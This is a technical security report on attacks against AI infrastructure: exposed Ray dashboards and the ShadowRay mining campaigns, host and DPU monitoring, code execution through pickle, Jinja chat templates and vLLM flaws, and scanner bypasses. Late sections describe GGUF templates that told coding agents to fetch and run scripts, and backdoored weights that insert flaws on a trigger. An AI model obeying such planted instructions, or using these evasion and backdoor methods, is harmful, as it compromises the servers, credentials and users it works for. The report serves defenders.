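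Developers can also submit a complete job through a web dashboard on the head node. The request contains a command, which need not be Python, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Anyscale's Saglam (2026) writes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that the dashboard and job interface execute submitted code by design, because that is "what Ray is for". Removing this function would make Ray useless, so a patch could only make Ray check who sent the request. Ray had no such check until November 2025, so anyone whose network traffic could reach the dashboard could run a program on the cluster.

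### Vulnerability or intended design

In late 2023, Protect AI, the researcher Sierra Haex and the security-testing company Bishop Fox reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed all but CVE-2023-48022, the lack of a check on who submits a job. That flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, and Bishop Fox rated it critical because an attacker could gain access to every node's operating system and perhaps to the credentials of the underlying cloud machines.

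Anyscale called the five reports bugs, not vulnerabilities, in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray's security documentation makes whoever runs the cluster responsible for isolation, and assumes a safe network and trusted code. Plenty of internal software is built on the same assumption. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale agreed that Ray should eventually have an access check, but postponed it because it was complex to build and might break existing clusters.

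Oligo's main objection was that Ray's own setup material undermined the assumption. Ready-made deployment templates and the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes set the dashboard to accept connections on every network interface of the machine. A firewall may still keep a cluster with this setting off the internet, but there is no further protection if a firewall rule is wrong. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface or the CVE.

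The CVE Program's exception for insecure defaults covers defaults that are both well documented and widely known. Ray's default was documented, but anecdotal evidence from Oligo's conversations suggests that it was not widely known. The label matters less to an operator than whether strangers can reach the dashboard, which the CVSS score does not take into account.

The argument resumed after Ray added an optional access check in November 2025. The check was off by default, which led to a second CVE. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the entry in NIST's vulnerability database, records that the CVE Program withdrew it in December because it was invalid under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the older CVE. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still rated the same complaint critical, at 9.3, when it was last modified in February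 2026.

### What a disputed CVE does to a patch queue

The CVE Program takes no side when it marks a CVE as disputed, so the developers of scanning tools must decide whether to report it. Oligo Security found that many tools leave disputed CVEs out. In early 2024, OSV did not contain CVE-2023-48022. A team that relied on such tools would have received a clean report for a cluster that anyone could control.

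A scanner that did include the CVE could still go wrong. OSV has since added it, but the description in its *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) names only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A tool that matched only those versions would pass a later release with the same open interface. The description in GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), from a database for scanning software dependencies, avoids that mistake because it has no such version numbers. But then every Ray cluster gets an alert, including the well-protected ones, and the patching team has no fixed version to install. A ticket with a severity score of 9.8 and no specified action tends to stay open or end up on a list of exceptions.

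Administrators can check whether a Ray cluster is exposed by trying to reach its dashboard, normally on port 8265, from outside the cluster. The installed version does not show this, because the same release can be safe on one network and open to everyone on another. Anyscale offers a free tool for the check, which takes minutes and interrupts nothing.

The process was much easier for another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, because everyone agreed. To stop web pages from sending jobs to a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop, Ray rejected any request whose browser identification began with "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that text. Attackers could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a hostile website and the developer's machine as the same site. Saglam writes that visiting a malicious page, or just loading a malicious advertisement, could then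 be enough to run commands on the laptop. The flaw scored 9.4, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), and attackers could also use it to get into other Ray machines on the same network.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, fixed the vulnerability. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 17 August 2026, 264 days after the fix, and gave federal agencies three days to upgrade. Saglam suggests that old copies survive in lists of pinned package versions, in the base images teams use to build containers, and in research notebooks that nobody shuts down.

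Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 fixed the browser flaw but left the new access check switched off. A team could therefore meet CISA's deadline and still have a dashboard that ran jobs for anyone who could reach it.

### What Ray has changed

The access check uses a token, a secret string that every machine and user of a cluster must send with each request. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged that open-source Ray had not previously enforced authentication and promised that tokens would later become the default. The documentation for Ray's current and in-development versions describes the stages of this change.

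| Ray version | Released | Token check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Before November 2025 | None |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | From 26 November 2025 | Available, but off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | From 2 October 2026 | On for a local cluster started from a Python script; if started from the command line, on only when a token already exists |
| 2.61 | Not released by 29 November 2026 | On for all clusters unless the operator turns it off |

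The command-line exception matters because many people start the head node of a larger cluster that way. If Ray finds no token, version 2.59 prints a warning and starts the cluster without a check, but version 2.61 will not start. The current release on PyPI, the public Python package index, was still 2.60.1 on 29 November.

The older Ray versions 2.53 to 2.58 still made up just over half of Ray downloads in the quarter before early October, according to pepy.tech's *ray*. None of them requires a token by default. The count includes automated downloads, so it does not reliably show how many clusters run each version.

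A Ray token never expires, and everyone on a cluster shares the same one, so Ray cannot use it to tell users apart. Ray stores the token as plain text and sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. The token still blocks most of the attacks described so far, because a stranger does not have it and a hostile web page cannot read it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a web page delete other people's jobs on Ray 2.53.0 and earlier, and a token would also help against that.

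Before November 2025, no patch existed for CVE-2023-48022, but operators could still protect their clusters. A firewall rule, or a proxy that required a password, would have kept strangers out without any change to Ray. Red Hat now builds such network restrictions into its AI platform, so customers get them even if they haven't read Ray's security pages.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Oligo Security reported the first campaign, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024, after finding hundreds of compromised clusters. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE was published. It was a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine back to an attacker, who can then run commands on it. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

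The attackers installed several cryptocurrency miners, including XMRig, a legitimate open-source program that criminals often misuse. Some copies ran only in memory. The clusters also held passwords for production databases and keys to OpenAI, Stripe and Slack accounts. With the keys to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, an intruder could have replaced a company's published models with altered ones. Job histories showed the attackers copying password files, but for most of the other keys, Oligo showed only that an intruder could have taken them. Oligo also estimated that the affected machines were worth almost $1 billion. That figure is the value of computing power that attackers might have controlled, not the amount victims lost.

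*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a successor run by different attackers. The Oligo researchers found it in early November 2025 and thought it might have begun in September 2024. To find victims, the attackers sent a harmless-looking job to many addresses. Any open dashboard that ran the job contacted a public callback service, which gave the attackers the dashboard's address. They then used Ray's scheduler to run an installer on every node of the cluster. Compromised clusters searched for more open dashboards, so the malware spread much like a worm.

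The installer set up reverse shells, XMRig and a scheduled task that fetched the newest version of the malware every 15 minutes from the code-hosting site GitLab. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours. Leftover comments in the code suggested that a language model had written much of it.

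The attacks again did more than steal computing power. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers also took database passwords and used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic. Miners have since reached AI servers by other routes, including the LiteLLM gateways that Gund and Maniath examined for Microsoft in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026).

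Lumelsky and Elbaz used the search engine Shodan to count Ray servers exposed to the internet, and they give the total as more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. Some of those servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they do not say how many servers were compromised. Exposure clearly grew, but the size of the increase is uncertain because they describe it both as tenfold and as growth from "a few thousand", which do not agree.

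### How the attackers hid and how researchers found them

The 2025 attackers gave their miner names such as "dns-filter", which sounds like a network service, and disguised other processes as "kworker", the name of a routine part of the Linux kernel. The miners used encrypted connections on port 443, as ordinary web traffic does, to reach a mining pool, a server that coordinates many miners and shares out the earnings. The attackers' scripts also killed competing miners, which would have slowed their own and might have drawn attention.

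One script reserved 60% of a cluster's processors, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as a way to avoid notice. The reservation would not have reliably limited the load, because Ray uses reservations to decide where a job fits and does not stop the job from using more. The researchers saw clusters at 99% or 100% processor use, though legitimate training jobs can use as much.

On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a hidden miner was running. The two readings alone do not prove this, because a loaded model waiting for requests would produce the same readings. An administrator could tell the difference by checking the GPU's power draw, which stays low when the chip is idle and rises when it mines.

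Oligo's evidence came largely from outside the victims' defences. The open dashboards displayed each cluster's job history, including the attackers' commands and the error messages they received. The GitLab account showed successive versions of the malware, and the mining pools published rankings, in which one attacker stood 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool in 2024. Oligo's two accounts describe no case in which a victim's security software raised the alarm. That doesn't show that such software fails, because a blocked attack would have left researchers much less to find.

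### What an agent on the host could have recorded

Nearly everything the attackers did took place in the ordinary part of the server, where an endpoint detection agent can see it. A real kworker is part of the kernel and has no program file on disk, so a process with that name that does have one is fake. Adding the scheduled task and login keys and editing the list of network addresses all changed files that rarely change on a compute node. Encryption hid what the miner sent to the pool, but the server still had to look up the pool's name and connect to it.

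Antivirus signatures would have worked unevenly against these attacks. On VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, 28 of 65 engines flagged one of the 2025 miners, while none of 59 flagged a script that the 2024 attackers used to gain administrator rights. These results cover only two files, and commercial products also watch behaviour, so they are not detection rates for a protected cluster. They do suggest that if an operator relied on file scanning alone, detection would have depended heavily on the choice of product.

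A scanner that reads files misses miners that run only in memory, but these miners still need a process and a network connection. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found a loader that called the kernel directly, bypassing the standard library that most programs use and evading tools that monitor it. An agent that receives its events from the kernel would still record the calls.

The harder problem, as on any research cluster, is distinguishing an attack from normal work. Ray jobs start shells so often that an alarm for each one would overwhelm the people monitoring them. Job records offered little help because Ray had no token authentication and could not distinguish authorized users from outsiders. The destinations of outgoing connections are a better signal, since very few training jobs have a reason to contact a mining pool. An operator can also block all outgoing connections except those to approved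 addresses, which would have stopped the download from GitLab, the reverse shells and the mining. Researchers would then need an internal copy of the public package sites, which is a real but modest burden.

Many of the compromised clusters ran Ray with full administrator rights, which would let an attacker switch off a monitoring agent. The central service should therefore raise an alarm whenever an agent stops reporting.

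### Processor cost and ARM servers

Operators often leave malware detection agents off GPU servers because the agents use processor time. There are few independent measurements of their effect on GPU clusters, and a supplier's figure for average processor use doesn't show the brief interruptions that can delay a whole job. Operators can measure the effect by running the same job several times on the same nodes, with and without the agent, and comparing how long it takes.

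One compromised cluster in the ShadowRay research would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent, and miners were using 60% of it. An agent that slowed all work on such a cluster by 1% would waste about $30,000 of computing a year, while miners holding 60% of it for one month would take about $150,000. The agent therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such month every five years, even without counting stolen models or passwords. With a 10% slowdown, it would waste more than it saved at that rate, so it is important to measure the slowdown.

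On some newer machines, the obstacle is the type of processor. NVIDIA pairs many of its GPUs with its own Grace processor, which uses the ARM instruction set, while most servers use x86. A program compiled for x86 will not run on Grace, so the security company has to build an ARM version of its agent. It also has to test that version on the kernels these servers use, some of which handle memory in blocks of 64 kilobytes instead of the usual 4. Even an agent that installs on ARM may lack some of its x86 features. If an operator's supplier has no suitable version, detection may still be possible with another product that supports the machine.

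The same barrier slows attackers only briefly. The copy of XMRig that Lumelsky and Elbaz list was an x86 program and would not have run on a Grace server. But XMRig's source code is public, so an attacker can compile an ARM version, and Python and shell scripts run on either processor.

### Code and data in GPU memory

An agent on the host can detect which process opened the GPU. It can also get data from the driver on how much GPU memory the process holds and how busy the chip is. But it cannot normally read that memory or determine whether the calculations belong to a language model or a cryptocurrency miner.

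*GPU-Assisted Malware* (Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis, 2010) showed that malware could unpack its code on the GPU, so that a tool watching only the main processor missed the step that revealed the malicious code. *You Can Type, but You Can't Hide* (Ladakis and colleagues, 2013) described a keylogger that ran on the GPU, read keystrokes directly from the computer's main memory and stored them in GPU memory, out of reach of antivirus software. Criminals have since used a version of the first technique in CoffeeLoader, Windows malware that the security company Zscaler described in 2025. It did part of its unpacking on the GPU, which hindered analysis on test machines without one.

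None of these programs ran entirely on the GPU. A GPU does not start work by itself, so a program on the host has to load the code and launch it. An agent therefore had a chance to notice each launch, even though it could not follow what the code did next. The keystroke reader also needed administrator rights at the start to find the right part of main memory. Server hardware can also restrict which parts of main memory a GPU may read, if the operator has turned that protection on.

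For a company that runs AI models, theft of data from GPU memory is probably a greater worry than hidden code. The memory holds the weights and users' prompts while the model runs. An intruder who controls the process that loaded the model can copy them out through normal driver calls, which a monitoring agent would record as the process's usual use of its own GPU. The ShadowRay attackers did not need to do this, because the model files were readable on disk.

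### Monitoring from a DPU

A DPU has its own memory and operating system, so an attacker who takes over the server does not automatically control the DPU. A monitor on the DPU is therefore much harder to switch off. It also uses none of the main processor's time.

NVIDIA announced DOCA Argus, monitoring software for its BlueField DPUs, in April 2025. Software of this kind reads the server's main memory over the internal connection between the DPU and the rest of the machine. The DPU receives only raw bytes, so the software must be matched to the way the server's exact version of the Linux kernel arranges its records. It goes through the kernel's list of running processes and identifies which program each process is running and which network connections it has open. It can then compare the result with what the server should be running and alert the security team. Security companies including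 Check Point and Trend Micro have announced products that use Argus.

NVIDIA, which sells Argus, states that it detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing agentless tools, with no effect on the server's performance. The speed comparison leaves out tools that run an agent on the host, which records events as they happen. NVIDIA's announcement also gave no figures for how many attacks Argus catches or how many false alarms it raises. To measure both, an independent test would need to run real attacks and normal jobs on the same servers.

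Reading memory at intervals can miss short commands. If a monitor takes one reading per second, a command that lasts a fifth of a second has only a 20% chance of appearing in a reading. A miner that runs for days will appear in every reading taken while it runs. The table compares the two approaches on the ShadowRay attacks, assuming that both work as designed.

| What the attackers did | Agent on the host | Monitor on the DPU |
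|---|---|---|
| Ran a brief command through Ray | Records it as it starts | May miss it between readings |
| Ran a miner for days under a false name | Records the process and its program file | Can find the process in main memory |
| Added a scheduled task to reinstall the miner | Records the changed file | Sees the later downloads and processes, but not normally the file on disk |
| Connected to a mining pool | Records the address and the process responsible | Records the address if the traffic passes through the DPU |
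| Mined on the GPU | Sees which process uses the GPU, but not the code it runs | Sees the process in main memory, but not the code in GPU memory |
| Gained rights to switch off security software | May stop recording | Keeps recording |

Confidential computing also blocks the DPU from reading the server's memory, just as it blocks the operator's other monitoring tools. A kernel update can rearrange the records that the monitor relies on, so the monitor needs an update too. An attacker who controls the kernel can remove a process from the list that the monitor follows, although a monitor can be designed to search for traces of the process elsewhere in memory. In many clusters, traffic between GPUs travels over separate links and never passes through the DPU.

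The DPU in a rented cloud server normally belongs to the provider, and the customer cannot install anything on it. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour, as many of the start-ups and laboratories that run Ray do, therefore have to rely on their own agent, limits on outgoing connections, and whatever monitoring the provider offers.

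## Malware in model files and the limits of scanning

The ShadowRay attackers came in through dashboards that strangers could reach. A cluster with no such opening can still run an attacker's program if someone on the team downloads a model that contains one. Most organisations take at least some of their models from public sites, mainly Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files.

### How a model file can contain a program

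A model in use is a set of Python objects in memory that hold its layers, settings and weights. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, a pile where each new item goes on top.

To rebuild one block of weights, a harmless file might first name a PyTorch function, which Python finds and puts on the stack. The next instructions add the function's inputs, such as the block's dimensions. Another instruction calls the function and leaves the finished block on the stack. The file's last instruction returns the top item on the stack, by now the whole model, to the program loading the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the instructions that matter for security into those that import a function or class by name, those that call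 it, and those that alter an existing object.

The pickle format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its input. Python then runs the command while loading the file, with all the permissions of the program that loads it. The same file can also rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Some inference engines also pass pickle data between servers, which creates the same weakness on a network connection.

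PyTorch adopted pickle as its official format in 2018, and much of the industry followed, according to Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because their sample leaves out older repositories, the lower figure reflects the formats chosen for new repositories, not how much pickle people still download. Joblib, NumPy and HDF5 files can also carry code, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025).

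### Why ordinary antivirus does poorly

Signatures match bytes that recur across copies of the malware, but the harmful part of a pickle file may be one short line of text that an attacker can reword for each upload. The functions it calls are legitimate parts of Python. The line may also sit inside a compressed archive next to gigabytes of weights, and it may only download the real malware later.

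Hugging Face runs ordinary antivirus as well as specialised scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists the verdicts on four example models, each with a different kind of pickle attack. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, flagged none of them. VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of its 77 engines detected. Four files are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is consistent with how signatures work.

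### How specialised scanners work

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and collects the name of every function the file would import. It then checks the names against a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist of dangerous functions and passes everything else. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags any function that isn't on its allowlist of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches and leaves users to judge functions on neither list.

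The same tests include two other kinds of tool. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors the system calls it makes. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since PyTorch 2.6, checks functions against an allowlist during loading and stops if the file references any other function.

| Test | Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, 84 malicious and 252 harmless files | ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
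| | ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| | PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| Pradhan and colleagues, 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless files | PickleScan | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| | ModelScan | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| | Fickling | 0 | 2,834 (94.5%) |
| | ModelTracer | 319 (10.6%) | 0 |
| | PyTorch's restricted loader | 961 (32.0%) | 54 (1.8%) |

The choice of files explains much of the difference between the two tests. Kellas and colleagues included many harmless models from libraries that need functions outside PyTorch's list, so the restricted loader blocked a lot of them. Pradhan and colleagues used popular text-generation models, which rarely need such functions. They also built all 3,000 malicious files to evade scanners, so PickleScan's score of zero is a worst case and doesn't measure how much everyday malware it would miss. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan flagged their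 examples of two of the three attack types.

The attack that bypassed the restricted loader worked only if the victim had first installed an altered Python package, which already let hostile code onto the machine. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger of poisoned packages than of a weakness in the loader.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) has the best recent figures on malware that people actually upload. The researchers examined 145,000 models that appeared on three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. One of the 41 opened a reverse shell, went undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times by the time the researchers caught it. They identified the 41 with their own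 tool, ModelShield, so the percentages don't account for any malware it missed.

### False alarms

Malicious models are rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about four in 10,000. At that rate, a scanner that checked 10,000 models, caught all four malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms.

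Qin and colleagues obtained Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 pickle files. Hugging Face had labeled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but the researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. Users who see a warning on a third of the files they open will probably stop reading the warnings.

Longer lists cannot fully solve this, because the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Some widely used image-recognition models, for example, need a general Python function that looks up any part of an object by name, which is also useful to attackers. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows a file's instructions in a simulated interpreter and assesses how the file uses each function. In its developers' own test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Even at that rate, if four in every 10,000 models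 were malicious, scanning 10,000 models would produce about 70 false alarms.

### Disclosed bypasses

Liu and colleagues searched systematically for gaps in four scanners. They found 22 routes by which five common AI libraries load pickle data, and all four scanners missed 19 of them completely. They also found 133 functions in Python and popular libraries that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. Some files crashed a scanner, so an operator should treat a crash or a missing result as a failed check. Hugging Face had no valid result for 685 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied.

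Protect AI updated its online scanner after receiving some of these reports, so the figures apply to the early 2025 versions. New gaps keep appearing. PickleScan's developers fixed four that Sonatype, a software security company, had reported. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) described three more that December, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026) records another, which PickleScan 1.0.3 fixed. Scanners need patching too, and files that passed an old version are worth scanning again after an update.

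Liu and colleagues also reported unsafe loading routes to the libraries' developers. The Keras team patched one. The team behind TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered another an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but put a second on a list of accepted risks for a year, saying it was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". NVIDIA's quoted reply did not include the number of models or customers affected, which an outsider would need to judge the claim.

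### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer way to store weights. Each file has a header that gives the number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes it as preventing code execution entirely. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loader, but independent auditors have examined the format, and its simplicity leaves few places for such bugs.

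But besides the weights, the engine needs a description of the model's layers, rules for splitting text into tokens, and often a template for formatting conversations. These come in other files, and some repositories also include Python code for a model design that the engine does not yet support. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, the engine downloads and runs that code.

In November 2026, JFrog found an account that had exploited this option, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The configuration file of a supposed Llama model pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys. A later repository from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

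Kellas and colleagues observed that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle version beside it. They also found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings. A rule that allows only safe formats therefore has to cover every file in the repository.

### A chat template that ran code in SGLang

GGUF is a file format for running language models efficiently, often on personal computers. Like safetensors, it stores weights as plain data, but the same file also holds settings, including the chat template. A model is trained on conversations with certain markers around each message, and the template adds those markers to new conversations. Templates need loops and conditions, so developers write them in Jinja, a small language originally used to build web pages.

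Jinja expressions can look up properties of Python objects. In Jinja's ordinary mode, a hostile template can follow those properties until it reaches functions that run commands. Jinja's sandboxed mode blocks the dangerous lookups, so an engine that processes untrusted templates needs it.

The inference engine SGLang used the ordinary mode in one place, its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-5760. The attacker publishes a GGUF file with a malicious template, and the victim downloads it and loads it in SGLang. When someone sends a request to the reranking address, SGLang processes the template, which runs the attacker's Python code on the server.

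An attacker can exploit the flaw only after someone chooses and loads the malicious model, although the flaw's CVSS score of 9.8 implies that no user action is needed. A server that only ever loads one model from a known publisher is therefore at much less risk than the score implies, even if its reranking address is open to the internet.

CERT/CC recommended switching to the sandboxed mode, which requires a small code change. It published the flaw on 20 April 2026 after receiving no response or patch from SGLang's maintainers, who also hadn't responded to reports of other flaws. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.11 contains a fix, although CERT/CC's notice doesn't mention one.

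This protection was feasible, and both the danger and the remedy were public knowledge before anyone reported the flaw in SGLang. The Hacker News points out that the Python package llama_cpp_python had the same kind of flaw in 2024, and that vLLM's developers fixed one in late 2025.

### Templates that a sandbox does not stop

A sandbox keeps a template from running commands, but the template can still change the text that goes to the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Two contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control. It was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that an engine never reads, so it did nothing by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*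 (2026), the attacker changed the template on 26 November 2026 so that the model began each reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The attack then worked only if a user, or an AI agent with command-line access, ran the command.

The other three models had templates that told coding agents to download and run a script. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Anyone who downloaded the trojan models before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction to start it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a copy of one still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

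Operators can defend against this with little effort. A template is readable text and usually short, so an administrator can compare it with the original developer's version. A team can also pin its downloads to one reviewed version of a repository, so that the publisher's later changes don't reach its servers automatically.

### Two vLLM protections that did not hold

Two flaws in the vLLM inference engine allowed a malicious repository to run code despite a protection vLLM's developers had built to prevent this. In both cases the attacker's material was outside the weights, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped.

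The first concerned `trust_remote_code`, an option that operators set to false to block Python code from a repository. But vLLM's code for two model families, Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5, hardcoded the option to true for some of their parts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* confirms that this overrode the operator's choice and affected Red Hat's AI products where customers used those models. Red Hat advised customers to load only trusted models and to block access to untrusted repositories.

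vLLM's developers had already fixed two related flaws, one in the code that reads a model's configuration and one in the startup code. The fixed values were in other files and survived both repairs. An automated test could have caught them by loading each supported type of model with the option off and checking that no code from the repository ran.

The records of this flaw list different affected versions. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), published on 27 March as CVE-2026-27893, describes the same mistake in the same two files and lists versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, appeared two months later and lists only version 0.14.1. A team that had upgraded to 0.18.0 in March could receive a second alert in May for a flaw it had already fixed. A tool that relied only on the later record could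 miss versions 0.15 to 0.17.

In the second flaw, CVE-2026-41523, the protection disappeared. Some models that compare or classify texts name an activation function, a simple mathematical step, in their configuration file. vLLM imports the function by that name, so it must check that the name refers to a harmless part of PyTorch. It did this with an `assert` statement, which stops a Python program if a condition is false.

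Programmers use `assert` to catch their own mistakes during development. In its optimised mode, Python skips all `assert` statements to save time. Without them, vLLM imported whatever the configuration file named. Corgea's *vLLM*, which reproduces the developers' advisory, lists three conditions for an attack: the victim loads a malicious model, Python runs in optimised mode, and the model is of the affected type. These conditions explain the relatively low severity score of 7.5 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026).

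A researcher reported the flaw on 2 April 2026, GitLab's advisory is dated 16 June, and version 0.22.0 contains the fix. The suggested repair was an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could restore the check by starting Python in its normal mode. The developers of Django, a web framework, had replaced all their `assert`-based security checks years earlier for the same reason, and common code-checking tools warn about such checks.

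### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Calls to known dangerous functions | Unlisted functions, and files the scanner cannot open | Staff time for false alarms |
| Allowing only safe formats | Code in weight files | Code in configuration files, templates and Python files | Converting some models and giving up others |
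| Restricted loader | Functions outside an approved list | Flaws in the loader, and attacks through other files | Some harmless models will not load |
| Signing | Changes made after the publisher signed | Malware from the publisher | Managing keys and checking signatures |
| Loading in an isolated process | Access to passwords, other systems and the internet | Damage inside the process, including false answers | Setup work and tighter network rules |

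Restricted loaders give the strongest protection for teams that still need pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some libraries avoid these rejections by turning the loader off, which removes the protection without the user asking. Kellas and colleagues built their own loader, PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It blocked every malicious file in their test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. It typically added less than 2% to loading time.

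Loaders can also have vulnerabilities. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, fixed in version 2.10.0, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. vLLM's developers had earlier tried to fix an unsafe loading flaw by turning on the restricted loader. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) records that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so vLLM's safety depended on which version of PyTorch was installed.

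To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes to confirm that they match. The ShadowRay intruders could have attempted to tamper with models using stolen Hugging Face keys. This check would have exposed such tampering, provided the publisher kept the signing key somewhere else. The signature has to cover the templates, configuration files and code as well as the weights. A signature proves only who signed the files, so the attacker behind the GGUF trojans could have signed the trojans too.

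Isolation works even against malware that nobody has recognised. A team can open a pickle file in a container that has no network connection and holds no passwords, save the weights as safetensors, and then delete the container. Any code in the pickle file runs once, inside a container with nothing worth stealing. The conversion takes minutes and is needed only once per model. It does not help with a malicious template or configuration file, which takes effect later in the inference engine, so the engine needs its own restrictions, especially on outgoing connections.

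A team can also watch what a model does in an isolated environment, but the results are hard to interpret because loading one model can trigger thousands of ordinary requests to the operating system. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier tool of this kind were harmless. ModelShield traces each request back to the operation that caused it. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, a negligible delay for a company that adopts a few new models a month, but it cannot detect code that stays inactive during the test.

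### Backdoors in the weights

A model can also be harmful without containing any malicious code. Someone who trains or modifies it can make it behave normally until a particular phrase or image appears, and then give a chosen wrong answer. A coding model might write secure programs for most users but insert a flaw when a certain company's name appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. The backdoor consists of slightly different values among billions of weights, and the engine processes them with the same multiplications and additions as any others.

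None of the defences in the table would detect it. A scanner finds no forbidden function, a restricted loader has nothing to block, and safetensors preserves the altered weights exactly. A model running in an isolated process makes no suspicious requests. A signature can show that nobody changed the weights after signing, but not that the publisher trained them honestly.

Liu and colleagues mention several methods for hiding malware in a model's weights. The hidden bytes do nothing until a separate program extracts and starts them, so an operator can still catch the attack at that point. The poisoned GGUF templates made a model produce harmful text, as a backdoor can, but restoring the original template fixes the problem. Removing a backdoor usually means retraining the model, and no test can try every phrase that might trigger it.

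## Patching a production vLLM server

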